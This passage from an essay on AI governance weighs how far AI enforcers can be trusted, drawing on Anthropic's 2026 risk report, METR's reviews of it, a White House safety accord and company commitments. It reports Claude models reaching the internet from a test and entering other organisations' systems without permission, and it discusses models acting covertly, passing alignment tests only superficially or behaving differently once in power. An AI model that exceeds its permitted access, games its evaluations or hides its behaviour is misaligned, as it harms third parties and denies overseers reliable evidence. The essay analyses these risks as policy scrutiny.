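That alternative leaves people with some ability to resist. Under a nightwatchman, settlers who discovered that their guard was breaking its own rules could do nothing, because its designers would have made it stronger than them. If it broke the rules subtly, for example by favouring one side in property disputes, the settlers might not notice.

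### How well anyone can predict an AI enforcer

People have to know what an AI will do once nobody can stop it, whether they rely on its self-interest, its concern for them or its design. The best evidence so far comes from attempts to assess much weaker models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considered it very unlikely that its models were severely misaligned in all situations without its knowledge. If they were, it thought its precautions were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models might be better at acting covertly or recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grew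 larger.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

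The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reasoning weakens the case for plans that depend on AI enforcers. If a model is safe mainly because it is too weak to do much damage, its good record is little evidence that an AI stronger than everyone it guards would also be safe.

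METR received much more access for two assessments that it published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that does AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

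AI companies have also had trouble explaining what their models have already done. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company told Congress that such incidents were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. None of the incidents was an attempt to seize power, but an enforcer has to stay within its permitted role even when someone has set it up incorrectly.

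In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that better auditing alone would resolve such questions, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to pass them. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedure, but nobody yet knows which procedure would show that an AI is safe to put in charge of anything irreversible.

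This uncertainty affects the three approaches differently. An AI that profits from the law needs only to be competent and to have something to lose, and people could check whether it keeps small contracts before they trust it with large ones. Slight concern for humans is harder to test, because a model without it could behave the same way to gain people's trust. People would need the most certainty about a nightwatchman, since one failure could be permanent. They could try AI enforcers first on tasks that they can still take back, such as monitoring a treaty or paying out a dividend. Good results would be encouraging but could not rule out that the AI would behave differently once it held all the power.

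### What governments and companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. According to Mascellino, it says that companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should:

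- monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure that they don't hack into systems;
- have an internal team check those controls;
- have an outside auditor check them too;
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing the process.

None of these terms concerns a guaranteed income, property, a vote, children, a life without AI or a share of space. The accord aims to prevent AI from causing harm, and any guarantee would depend on that. But a few owners could still end up with everything without anyone violating the accord.

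The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord also states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

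Some companies have gone further towards sharing wealth, but Anthropic's stockholders still have to approve its gift of shares to a public benefit fund, and OpenAI has only recommended that governments create a public wealth fund.

Companies can also change the rules they set for themselves. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, complains that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the change was needed for flexibility and lists other decisions that cost the company money, including the gift of shares. Both accounts can be accurate, because even sincere companies face the commitment problem.

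Calvin also criticises a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and he thinks some of its language was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous uses of AI. Amodei agrees that the company could have handled this better. Such a national law might bring useful common standards, but depending on its wording, it could also prevent a state from setting aside AI-free territory or requiring public offices to keep human staff.
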